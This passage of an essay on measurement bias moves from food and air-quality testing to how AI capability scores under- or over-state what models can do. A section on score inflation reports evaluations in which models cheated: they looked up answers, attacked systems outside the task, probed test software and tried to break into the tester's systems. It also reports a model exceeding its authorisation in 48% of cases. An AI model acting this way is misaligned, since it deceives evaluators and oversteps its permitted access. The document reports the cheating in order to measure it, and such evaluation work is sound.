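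A constant loss would matter much less. If the filters always lost a quarter of the particle mass, and researchers had linked illness to readings from the same kind of filter, any limit based on their work would already account for the loss. Adding the missing quarter back would make the air look more dangerous than the studies found. But when the loss depends on the weather, a limit based on studies in cool cities is too lenient in warm ones.

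### When a definition is legitimate

These cases suggest three conditions for treating a procedure as the definition of a quantity instead of a biased way of measuring something else.

The limit has to be on the same scale as the result. HbA1c meets this condition because the treatment targets came from trials that reported on the scale NGSP preserves. Extractable lead would not meet it if the health authority had set its limit for total lead. In that case, it can be enough to convert the limit and leave the result unchanged, as long as the conversion is reliable.

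The procedure has to be fixed and reproducible. CCQM asks for an internationally agreed method that gives "a stable reference point in time". The moisture content of grain doesn't qualify, because countries oven-dry their samples under different rules and get widely different results. HbA1c did not meet this condition in 1993, when a target of 7% would have meant different things in different laboratories. It does now, and NGSP uses regular comparisons with the IFCC's network to check that the relation between the two scales isn't drifting.

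Finally, the relation between the defined quantity and the outcome of concern must stay stable, which is the hardest condition to check. In a study of 507 people at ten centres, HbA1c accounted for 84% of the variance in average glucose. The remaining scatter was about 40% as large as the original spread, so HbA1c gives only a rough idea of one person's average. The trials linked HbA1c directly to complications, which is a better reason to rely on it. But NGSP warns that unusual forms of haemoglobin, and conditions that change how long red cells live, can make results misleadingly high or low. Red cells that die early have had less time to collect glucose, so a patient may have a correctly measured low HbA1c and dangerously high glucose. That patient needs a different test, though the definition remains sound for most others.

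The relation can also stop holding because people respond to the measurement, as the milk suppliers did. A procedure that worked well while nobody had a reason to exploit it may fail once money depends on the result.

### Does redefinition hide the error?

Defining the quantity by the method can look like removing an error by renaming it. A laboratory that learns its acid misses a fifth of the lead can change "lead" to "extractable lead" on the certificate and no longer have a method bias, even though the soil is no safer. By the same reasoning, the factory whose machine reads 4.0 µm short could sell its parts by "length as indicated by our machine" and also have zero bias.

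The factory would fail the test above. Its customer's drawing gives the tolerance in ordinary millimetres, and the part has to fit a housing that somebody else made with another machine. The probe also wears, so the procedure isn't fixed. The laboratory's case depends on its client's limit. If that limit is for lead extractable by the same acid treatment, the new name is more accurate than the old one, but if it is for total lead, the new name conceals a known shortfall in the result.

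Even with a legitimate definition, *M* and *Q* still differ, but responsibility for the difference moves from the laboratory to whoever sets the limit. This is often sensible, since a health authority with years of studies can judge better than a single laboratory how extractable lead relates to illness. It works only if the authority knows it has this responsibility. NIST therefore asks anyone reporting such a result to state which method defines the measurand and to show this in the quantity's name, for instance by adding the word "conventional". The uncertainty should include doubt about how well the laboratory carried out the method.

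Names tend to get shortened, though. For Kjeldahl protein, CCQM recommends the narrower measurand "amount of nitrogen in a food/feed sample", which is exactly what the method determines, but few shoppers would recognise it as the protein content of their milk. The objection is right to that extent, because a qualifier that appears in the laboratory's report but not on the packet doesn't protect people who read only the packet.

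Chemists handle this better for pH, the measure of acidity. In principle, pH depends on the activity of a single ion, hydrogen, which no thermodynamically valid method can measure, so laboratories calculate it using an agreed convention for one term. Since 2002 the international recommendation has also described how to add an uncertainty for the convention, for anyone who wants full traceability to the International System of Units. The chemist with the garden soil could similarly put two results on the certificate. If the extraction was done properly, these would be 50 mg/kg for extractable lead and the partly corrected estimate of about 55 mg/kg for total lead, with its much larger uncertainty.

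## Fourth reason: a rule or convention fixes the uncorrected number

A laboratory sometimes knows that its results are too low, and roughly by how much, but still reports them unchanged because a rule or agreement allows it. The quantity in these cases exists independently of the method, unlike crude fibre or extractable lead. A legal limit on a pesticide in lettuce, for example, applies to all of that pesticide in the lettuce, including any that the laboratory's solvent doesn't wash out. Eurachem's decision steps allow for such cases by having the laboratory check whether a rule requires or forbids a correction before it considers whether the correction is reliable.

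### Recovery

Chemists call the fraction of a substance that an analysis retrieves its *recovery*. To measure it, a laboratory adds a known amount of the substance to a clean sample and runs the whole analysis:

recovery = (amount found / amount added) × 100%.

Suppose a chemist adds a pesticide to clean lettuce at 1.00 mg/kg and measures 0.82 mg/kg. The recovery is 82% and the bias is −18%. To correct a later result, the chemist multiplies it by 100/82, or about 1.22.

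Some pesticide stays behind in the lettuce, and the chemist loses more when purifying and concentrating the extract. Other substances in the sample can also weaken or strengthen the detector's signal, and a stronger signal can raise the recovery above 100%.

Recovery can underestimate the bias, because a pesticide just added to chopped lettuce may come off more easily than one the plant took up in the field. In that case the method retrieves less than 82% of the real residue, and even the corrected result is too low.

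Some methods build the correction into the measurement. The laboratory adds to every sample a version of the pesticide made with heavier isotopes, which behaves almost identically but gives a separate signal. If 18% of the added version is lost, about 18% of the original probably is too. The ratio of the two signals cancels the loss, so the laboratory doesn't need to correct for it separately.

### How EU rules differ

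Of three sets of EU rules on food, the pesticide rules are the most tolerant. They are set out in the European Commission's *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis*, in the version that laboratories had to adopt by January 2024. As "a practical approach", results "do not have to be adjusted for method bias" when the average bias is below 20% and the expanded uncertainty stays within a default of 50%. Above 20%, a laboratory "can" correct the result mathematically. The guidance normally accepts methods with average recoveries between 70% and 120%, so a method that recovers only 75% of the pesticide may still be accepted.

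A new edition of this guidance came out in late 2025, according to *EU* (2026), a bulletin from the nut and dried-fruit trade body INC. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/748* (2026), which sets the pesticide monitoring programme for 2027 to 2029, still refers laboratories to the earlier edition.

From January 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026) makes the guidance's principles on reporting and interpreting results binding, so that all member states enforce the limits in the same way. It requires authorities to take account of the uncertainty and, "if necessary, the correction for recovery", but its rule on compliance gives no figure for when a correction becomes necessary.

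The rules for mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce in foods such as grain and nuts, generally favour correction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782* (2023) requires laboratories to report results "corrected for recovery, where appropriate and relevant", and to state when they have done so. They must also report the recovery rate, unless the method corrects for bias automatically. Correction is unnecessary only when recovery is between 90% and 110%, a range half as wide as the one for pesticides.

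For veterinary drugs, the rules more or less assume a correction. The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808* (2021) defines recovery as the "recovery corrected amount" found, divided by the amount added. This means that the laboratory corrects its result first, then checks how close the corrected figure is to the known amount. It can correct using a multiplying factor, an added reference substance, a calibration made in the same kind of sample, or a combination of these.

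Under the older veterinary rules, in a text from the European Commission (2022), a laboratory that used a fixed correction factor had to measure recovery again in every batch of samples to keep the factor from going out of date. If the new figure fell outside set limits, the laboratory generally had to use that batch's own recovery instead.

| | Pesticide residues | Mycotoxins | Veterinary drugs |
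|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Not needed if the average bias is under 20% | Where appropriate and relevant; not needed at 90–110% recovery | Assumed when judging the method |
| A sample breaks the limit when | The result minus its expanded uncertainty is above the limit | The result, corrected if applicable, minus its expanded uncertainty is above the limit | The result reaches a decision limit set above the legal limit |

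Correcting for recovery can change whether a sample is found to exceed a legal limit. Suppose the limit is 1.0 mg/kg, a laboratory with 82% recovery measures 1.7 mg/kg, and the expanded uncertainty is the default 50% of the result.

| Treatment | Result | Result minus 50% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left uncorrected, as the pesticide guidance permits | 1.70 mg/kg | 0.85 mg/kg | Complies |
| Corrected for recovery, as for a mycotoxin | 2.07 mg/kg | 1.04 mg/kg | Breaks the limit |

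If the substance were a veterinary drug, the sample would probably fail with or without correction. The decision limit for an authorised drug is the level at which the laboratory can be at least 95% certain that the sample exceeds the legal limit. With a standard uncertainty of 0.15 mg/kg, the decision limit is about 1.25 mg/kg. Correction would matter for a lower reading, such as 1.1 mg/kg, which would pass uncorrected but fail once corrected to 1.34 mg/kg.

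### The chemists' arguments

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) tried to settle the question in its *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement* (1999). The main argument for correcting is the GUM's, that an analysis is supposed to come as close as possible to the true amount.

A second argument concerns trade. If an exporter's laboratory recovers 75% of a toxin and an importer's recovers 95%, a shipment containing 10 µg/kg gives average results of 7.5 and 9.5 µg/kg. Leaving uncertainty aside, the shipment would pass a limit of 9 µg/kg at the exporter's port and fail it at the importer's. Correcting both results for recovery gives 10 µg/kg.

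The main argument against correcting is that the recovery estimate comes from a few samples and can vary with the food and the concentration, so it may be as unreliable as the chemist's estimate for the garden soil.

The strength of this objection can be checked against the pesticide guidance, which requires at least five replicates at each concentration tested and allows them a relative standard deviation of up to 20%. At that limit, the average of five replicates has a relative standard uncertainty of 20%/√5, or about 9%. Under the earlier rule, a correction is worthwhile when the estimated bias exceeds 1.41 times its uncertainty, so a laboratory with data this poor should correct for any loss greater than about 11%.

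That is close to the 10% at which laboratories start to be expected to make a correction under the mycotoxin rules. Scatter in the recovery tests therefore can't justify the 20% allowed for pesticides, though doubt about whether one food behaves like another might justify it. A simpler explanation is that a 20% bias looks small beside an expanded uncertainty of 50%. But that 50% corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 25%, so the bias can be almost as large. The GUM allows people to ignore a correction only if it is insignificant compared with the standard uncertainty.

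IUPAC recommended correcting results unless the method defines the quantity, the recovery is close to 100%, or the authority based its legal limit on uncorrected data.

Eurachem's options for an uncorrected bias (no action, separate reporting or a larger uncertainty) come from IUPAC. For the lettuce, separate reporting would mean giving 1.7 mg/kg and a recovery of 82%, each with its uncertainty. An inspector could then apply the legal rule to the first figure, and a researcher could combine the two. If the laboratory takes no action, the researcher has no recovery figure to use, so IUPAC's insistence that every report state whether the laboratory has corrected the result matters at least as much as which option the laboratory chooses.

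### Ozone monitors that all read low

In the pesticide case, each laboratory has its own bias. Ground-level ozone is an unusual case in which monitors all over the world shared one. Ozone is a pollutant that irritates the lungs, and most monitoring stations measure it by shining ultraviolet light through a tube of air. Ozone absorbs some of the light, and the instrument calculates the concentration from how much gets through:

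*n* = ln(*I*₀/*I*) / (σ*L*).

Here *n* is the number of ozone molecules per cubic centimetre, *I*₀ and *I* are the light intensities without and with ozone, and *L* is the length of the tube. The *absorption cross-section*, σ, measures how strongly a single molecule absorbs light of that wavelength. At 70 parts per billion (ppb), the ozone in a 90 cm tube absorbs only about 0.18% of the light.

The instrument measures the light, but its operator takes σ from the literature. For decades, networks used the value Hearn measured in 1961, 1.147 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm². Because σ is in the denominator, a value that is too high makes every ozone reading too low by nearly the same percentage. Calibrating one monitor against another does not reveal the error if both use the same σ.

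Later measurements mostly gave lower values. One that the BIPM published in 2015 was 1.8% below Hearn's. Hodges, Viallon, Brewer and colleagues (2019) then reviewed the published measurements in *Recommendation of a consensus value of the ozone absorption cross-section at 253.65 nm based on a literature review* and recommended 1.1329 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm², with a standard uncertainty of about 0.3%. Hearn's value is 1.2% higher, a difference four times the uncertainty of the new value. By the GUM's standards, the effect was now recognised and well measured.

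The networks still did not correct their readings immediately. The metrology institutes agreed under CCQM, the international committee that also rules on method-defined quantities, to adopt the new value together, starting in 2025. In the meantime, stations kept reporting ozone values that they had good reason to think were about 1.2% too low.

There were good reasons to wait. A country that switched alone would have seemed to have dirtier air than its neighbours. A sudden rise of 1.2% in a long record could also be mistaken for a real change in the atmosphere. If ozone were rising by 0.3% a year, the switch would look like four years of growth. Networks that had adopted the 2015 figure would also have raised their readings by 1.8% and later had to lower them by about 0.5%.

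Even a shift this small can change which places meet legal air-quality limits. In *Updated ozone absorption cross section will reduce air quality compliance*, Sofen, Evans and Lewis (2015) applied the 1.8% revision to existing monitoring data and found that more sites would break those limits, although the air had not changed.

An invented example shows how a small shift can have a large effect. Suppose a country has 1,000 monitoring sites whose ozone figures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 65 ppb and a standard deviation of 6 ppb, and the limit is 70 ppb:

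| Change in σ | Increase in readings | Sites above 70 ppb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 |
| To the 2019 value | 1.2% | 245 |
| To the 2015 value | 1.8% | 264 |

Raising every reading by 1.2% increases the number of sites over the limit by about a fifth, because many sites lie just below it. The effect would be much smaller in a country where nearly all sites were far from the limit.

### What makes a convention defensible

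The ozone convention worked fairly well because every station that used Hearn's value had the same percentage error from this source, so comparisons between cities remained fair. Anyone can also convert the old records to the new scale by multiplying them by 1.147/1.1329, or 1.0124. Such a convention loses very little information, provided the records show which value of σ each station used.

The pesticide guidance sets which number laboratories report, but their biases can still differ. Two laboratories with recoveries of 81% and 119% can both leave their results uncorrected. For a lettuce containing 2.0 mg/kg of a pesticide, their readings would average 1.6 and 2.4 mg/kg. Under a limit of 1.0 mg/kg, the first laboratory would usually pass the lettuce and the second would usually fail it. The default uncertainty of 50% partly allows for such differences, because it comes from tests in which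 many European laboratories analyse the same samples. But if all of them lost 15% of a pesticide, comparing their results would not reveal the loss.

The limit also has to take account of the bias, as it does under the EU rules on preparing samples. A laboratory removes a peach's stone before analysis but counts the stone's weight in the calculation as if it contained no pesticide. If the flesh contains 1.1 mg/kg and makes up 90% of the fruit's weight, the laboratory reports 0.99 mg/kg. That figure is too low for someone who eats only the flesh, but the European Commission requires laboratories to prepare samples the way regulators did when they set the limit, so the figure can be compared with the limit.

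Recovery is harder to match in this way. Regulators base pesticide limits largely on field trials. Growers in these trials use the product as directed, and a laboratory measures what remains on the crop. If the trial results were uncorrected too, correcting only the inspector's result would make the limit stricter than intended. This is IUPAC's third exception, but it justifies leaving the result uncorrected only if recoveries in the trials and the inspections are similar. If the trial laboratory recovered 95% of the pesticide and the inspector's laboratory recovers 82%, the inspector's result is about 14% too low for a fair comparison with the limit.

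The ozone limit probably already included most of the bias. If researchers linked illness to readings from monitors that used Hearn's value, a limit of 70 ppb based on their work corresponds to an actual concentration of 70.9 ppb. In that case, the old readings were suitable for checking compliance, for the same reason that doctors can keep using an HbA1c scale that reads high. But the bias still affected atmospheric chemists' comparisons of the readings with calculations from physical laws.

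Finally, someone needs the authority to change the convention and the limit together. The metrology institutes could change the cross-section σ everywhere, but they do not set air-quality limits. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted the new cross-section in 2023 and left the limit at 70 ppb, which made the limit 1.2% stricter.

The agency could have raised the limit to 70.9 ppb to keep the same level of protection. The 0.9 ppb difference is small compared with the uncertainty about which level of ozone is harmful, so leaving the limit unchanged was reasonable. But that is still a decision about public health, and regulators should make such decisions openly instead of letting them follow from a change in a physical constant.

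A shared rule can be worth keeping even when it doesn't meet all of these conditions. AISI keeps its token budget fixed in one series of tests so that the results are comparable, and the ozone networks had a similar reason for changing together. But comparability alone only justifies comparing the numbers with each other, and doesn't show that any of them is accurate enough to check against a limit set on another scale.

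### Who bears the error

When readings are compared with a limit, a bias that always goes in the same direction harms the same people every time. Readings that are too low benefit the grower, importer or polluter and harm the people who eat the food or breathe the air. Random errors, by contrast, harm each side some of the time.

The EU food rules already favour the seller. An authority can reject a batch only when it exceeds the limit "beyond reasonable doubt", so it first subtracts the measurement uncertainty from the result. With the default uncertainty of 50%, a pesticide reading must be more than twice the limit for the batch to be rejected. When a mycotoxin limit applies to a group of toxins, the laboratory counts any toxin too scarce to measure reliably as zero. For veterinary drugs at the lowest concentrations, the European Commission accepts methods whose average result is up to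 50% too low, but no more than 20% too high.

There is a good case for much of this, because a false accusation can destroy a shipment and a business. The pesticide rule gives strong protection against one. Suppose a laboratory's results have a standard deviation of 25% of their average, the most that the default uncertainty allows, and follow a normal distribution. The chance that one result leads to rejection is then:

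| True content | Result corrected for recovery | Uncorrected, with 82% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the limit | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1.5 times the limit | 9% | 0.6% |
| 2 times the limit | 50% | 19% |
| 2.5 times the limit | 79% | 54% |
| 3 times the limit | 91% | 77% |

Leaving out the correction gives almost no extra protection to a grower whose lettuce is at the legal limit, because that lettuce is already very unlikely to be wrongly rejected. It mainly helps growers whose lettuce contains one and a half to three times the limit.

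Regulators chose to subtract the uncertainty and published the rule, so anyone can see how large an allowance the seller gets. Leaving the bias uncorrected adds a second allowance, whose size depends on which laboratory receives the sample. If regulators want to protect sellers more, they can subtract a larger uncertainty from a corrected result, so that every seller gets the same treatment.

The mycotoxin rules stop sellers from exploiting poor measurement. A seller may have a second sample analysed in its defence, and a less precise laboratory would subtract a larger uncertainty, making a violation harder to prove. The European Commission therefore doesn't let the second result overturn the official one if it falls short of proving a violation only because its uncertainty is larger. The pesticide guidance has no comparable rule to stop a laboratory with 81% recovery from being more lenient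 than one with 100%.

Authorities also use the same pesticide results to estimate how much of each substance the public eats, and compare that intake with a dose that toxicologists consider safe. The laboratory's losses don't affect that dose, so nothing offsets an 18% shortfall in the measured residue.

The new pesticide regulation makes an exception when the amount found in a food could push someone's short-term intake above the safe dose. The authority may then subtract a smaller uncertainty, based on the laboratory's own performance. With an expanded uncertainty of 25%, the uncorrected reading of 1.7 mg/kg becomes 1.28 mg/kg, and the lettuce fails. But the authority decides whether the exception applies by calculating the intake from the amount found. If that amount is uncorrected, a lettuce that would push intake just above the safe dose can look safe, and the authority then has to subtract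 the full 50%.

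## How large under-elicitation is and how AI scores are reported

AI testers have no model of known capability to check against, so they run the same model with weaker and stronger elicitation and compare the scores. In 2026, several testers published the differences, which range from almost zero to most of the scoring scale.

### Hacking tasks with twenty times the budget

AISI tracks progress in hacking partly through a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It measures a task's length by estimating how long a human expert would take. AISI estimates that the strongest models it had tested by mid-2026 have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

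A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated with the smaller budget that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so the larger budget raises the measured horizon by as much as about 13 months of progress would. A government that planned around the 2-hour figure would be roughly a year behind what the models can do with the larger budget.

The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the 2-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the higher estimate depends on extending a fitted curve past the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and relies on expert guesses for the rest.

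There is better evidence that some tasks need a large token budget. In tests that AISI ran in parallel with the security firm Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only in attempts that used between 10 and 50 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

AISI also found that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If that pattern held, a twentyfold increase from 50 million tokens to a billion would add about as many points as the twentyfold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million. One model used a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The pattern has to break down eventually, because success can't exceed 100%,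 but it provides no natural budget at which to stop and call the score complete.

### Mathematics, medicine and software

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), whose AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* is the source of many of these results, also tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. Three of the models were from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

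Each model made ten long attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts, the testers told it only that they had saved its answer. In the other five, they told it whether the answer was right, or gave it a partial score on the medical questions. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, it replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called *compaction*.

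The table compares the largest budget in common use with the largest one tested. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
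| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | under 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to gain little from a larger token budget mostly because testers already give it a large one. Its gain per doubling is close to FrontierMath's. Some published TerminalBench tests stop at around 0.9 million tokens, where the shortfall is much bigger. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens, but doesn't say whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase.

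On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly moved when the token budget rose more than six-hundredfold. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack.

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that some of the problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

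### A measured gain is only part of the shortfall

Let *S*₀ be the reported score, *S*₁ the score with the stronger elicitation that somebody tried, and *S*\* the score with the elicitation that the question calls for, such as whatever a well-funded attacker would use. The shortfall is

*S*\* − *S*₀ = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) + (*S*\* − *S*₁).

An experiment measures the first bracket, the gain from one known improvement. It leaves the second bracket unknown.

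Usually there is reason to think that the second bracket is positive. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for everything and did not tailor it to any benchmark. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what simple methods can achieve. Many of the scores were also still rising at the end. To check this, they took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate:

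*g* = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

They counted a score as having levelled off if *g* was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks. Even a score that has levelled off might rise with a different scaffold.

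But the second bracket can be negative if the testers give the model help that a real user would not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give the model that feedback, though a hacker can, because they can see whether an attack worked.

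The scoring rule also leans upward. McFadyen and colleagues give a model full credit for a task from the moment it first submits a right answer, even if it later changes its mind. In their notation, if attempt *i* reaches its best score *s*ᵢ after κᵢ tokens, its score with a budget of *t* is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

This measure can rise as *t* grows but never fall, so it cannot show harm from extra tokens, although other researchers have found that longer runs sometimes make models worse. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a poorer one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The conclusions about larger budgets held under all of these scoring rules.

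Calling a score a "lower bound" is therefore safest for tasks where the user can recognise success, which include most hacking and programming. For an open-ended question in medicine or an unfamiliar science, a score that gives credit if any of a dozen answers is right may be higher than the user would ever get.

### ARC-AGI-3: what a model remembers between moves

Tokens are only one part of elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, and its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number human players needed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official test setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work the game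 out again.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and used compaction on long records, as it does in the company's own products. On the public games its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. (The model's official score was 7.8%, but not on the public games, so comparing that figure with 38.3% would exaggerate the gain.)

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found the same kind of effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers OpenAI's next flagship model. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested the model in both setups on games it does not fully publish, at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the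 model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The same change to the same model on the same games adds between 36 and 80 points, depending on one other setting. Gains from separate improvements therefore can't just be added together. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the standard setup, but less than one point when the model keeps its reasoning.

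Better elicitation was also cheaper here. At maximum effort the adapted run cost about $17,000 and the standard one about $26,000.

In November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The gap between the best scores in each setup had narrowed from 37 points to 30, but this does not show that the standard setup had become a better test, because a model that scores 70% with it can gain at most 30 points from an adapted one.

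### Whether a correction carries over to another model

AISI cites research suggesting that better elicitation can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A tester could use a single conversion figure like this only if the gain were similar across models, and the measurements show that it often isn't.

If a tester had applied OpenAI's July result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 25 points, to GPT-6 Astra in September, the correction would have raised the score from 62.7% to about 88%, still 12 points below what the adapted setup produced. The same correction might have been almost useless for a model from another company. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for running models, reports 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its own software, against an official 30.16%. If both runs used the same games, the gain was 70 points. However, Strands Agents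 is advertising its product, and a toolkit may solve part of the task itself. ARC Prize makes that point about another setup that let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, and treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

The averages in the budget experiments hide similar differences. On FrontierMath, the ±11.0 is nearly as large as the gain. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

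AISI finds that newer models usually gain more from a larger token budget, so a correction goes out of date. For models released over the previous year, it found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper doubles them every 2.9 months. The ratio between the two horizons would then double in about eight months, so a tester who measured a correction factor of seven this spring would need a factor of fourteen by the winter.

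Newer models don't gain more from every kind of elicitation, though. McFadyen and colleagues also compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them across ten shorter ones, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. On all five benchmarks, the benefit tended to be smaller for newer models, with rank correlations between benefit and release date from −0.33 to −0.73. (−1 would mean that every newer model gained less than every older one.) These correlations are rough because each benchmark had only six models, but three of the newer models did slightly worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split.

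The reason seems to be how the models have improved. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mostly solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently, while reductions in token use are less regular. A model that can keep a long attempt on course has less need to start over. These improvements are averages, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

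The gain also depends on how close a model is to the top or bottom of the scale. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models tested stopped improving before the budget ran out. The oldest seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the 32 steps. The models in between were still improving. A correction in percentage points would therefore have to vary along the scale, like the temperature sensor's calibration curve, and be measured again for each kind of task.

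The direction of the effect carries over from one model to another better than its size does. A tester who knows that a hacking evaluation used a small token budget can be fairly confident that a larger one would raise the score, but needs tests on that model, or a very similar one, to estimate by how much.

### Effects that push scores up

The total bias in a score is the amount by which other effects inflate it minus the shortfall from under-elicitation, so correcting for only one of the two can make the score less accurate.

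Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks but finds the answers to five of them on the internet instead of working them out. With a larger budget, it could have worked out another eight. The right score is 33. A tester who adds the eight and overlooks the five reports 38, which is further from the right score than the original 30.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used another AI model to search the records of its hacking tests, and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models looked up solutions online, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. One model, given a task that a setup mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems,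 which set off a security alert.

These are attempts to cheat, and they don't show that AISI's scores are too high. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the published results. That check may not work everywhere. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Asking the models doesn't help much in finding cheating either. When AISI asked them about what they had done, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

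Counting cheated successes as failures can also make a score too low. Reviewers who do this assume that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and sometimes it could have. The fairest remedy is to block the shortcut and run the attempt again.

Like the gain from elicitation, the inflation from cheating differs between models. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task exceed their authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A correction for cheating based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been badly wrong for GPT-6 Astra.

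Leaked test items can inflate a score by much more. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Descriptions of old vulnerabilities are all over the internet, so a model may have read about the very ones in the test. OpenAI acknowledged that concern and built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The technology site noze gives the company's figures for both:

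| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

The scores drop by 67 and 61 points, more than almost any gain from elicitation described above. Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the drop, because the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to know how difficult each set is for someone who has seen neither.

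Whether a score is too high or too low overall therefore depends on the test. AISI's hacking tasks are private, its staff check for cheating, and success is easy to verify, so a score from a small budget is very probably too low. For a public benchmark with old questions, the direction of the error is unclear until someone tests the model on new ones. A score of 100% on the original ExploitBench can't be too low, however weak the elicitation was.

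### How testers and developers report their scores

AISI's regular time-horizon figures are unadjusted. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens for comparability and because the horizons would be impossible to calculate without the cap. Both the cap and AISI's simple scaffold lower the scores.

The second reason is that a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, can't be estimated unless the model fails some of the long tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. The cap keeps the old tasks hard enough to distinguish between models. Longer tasks would do the same without restricting the models, and AISI is developing harder ones.

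AISI explains its figure using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it estimates would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given AISI's setup, 2.5 million tokens, and tasks similar to those in the suite. Each of those conditions matters, and shortening the result to "16 minutes" leaves them out.

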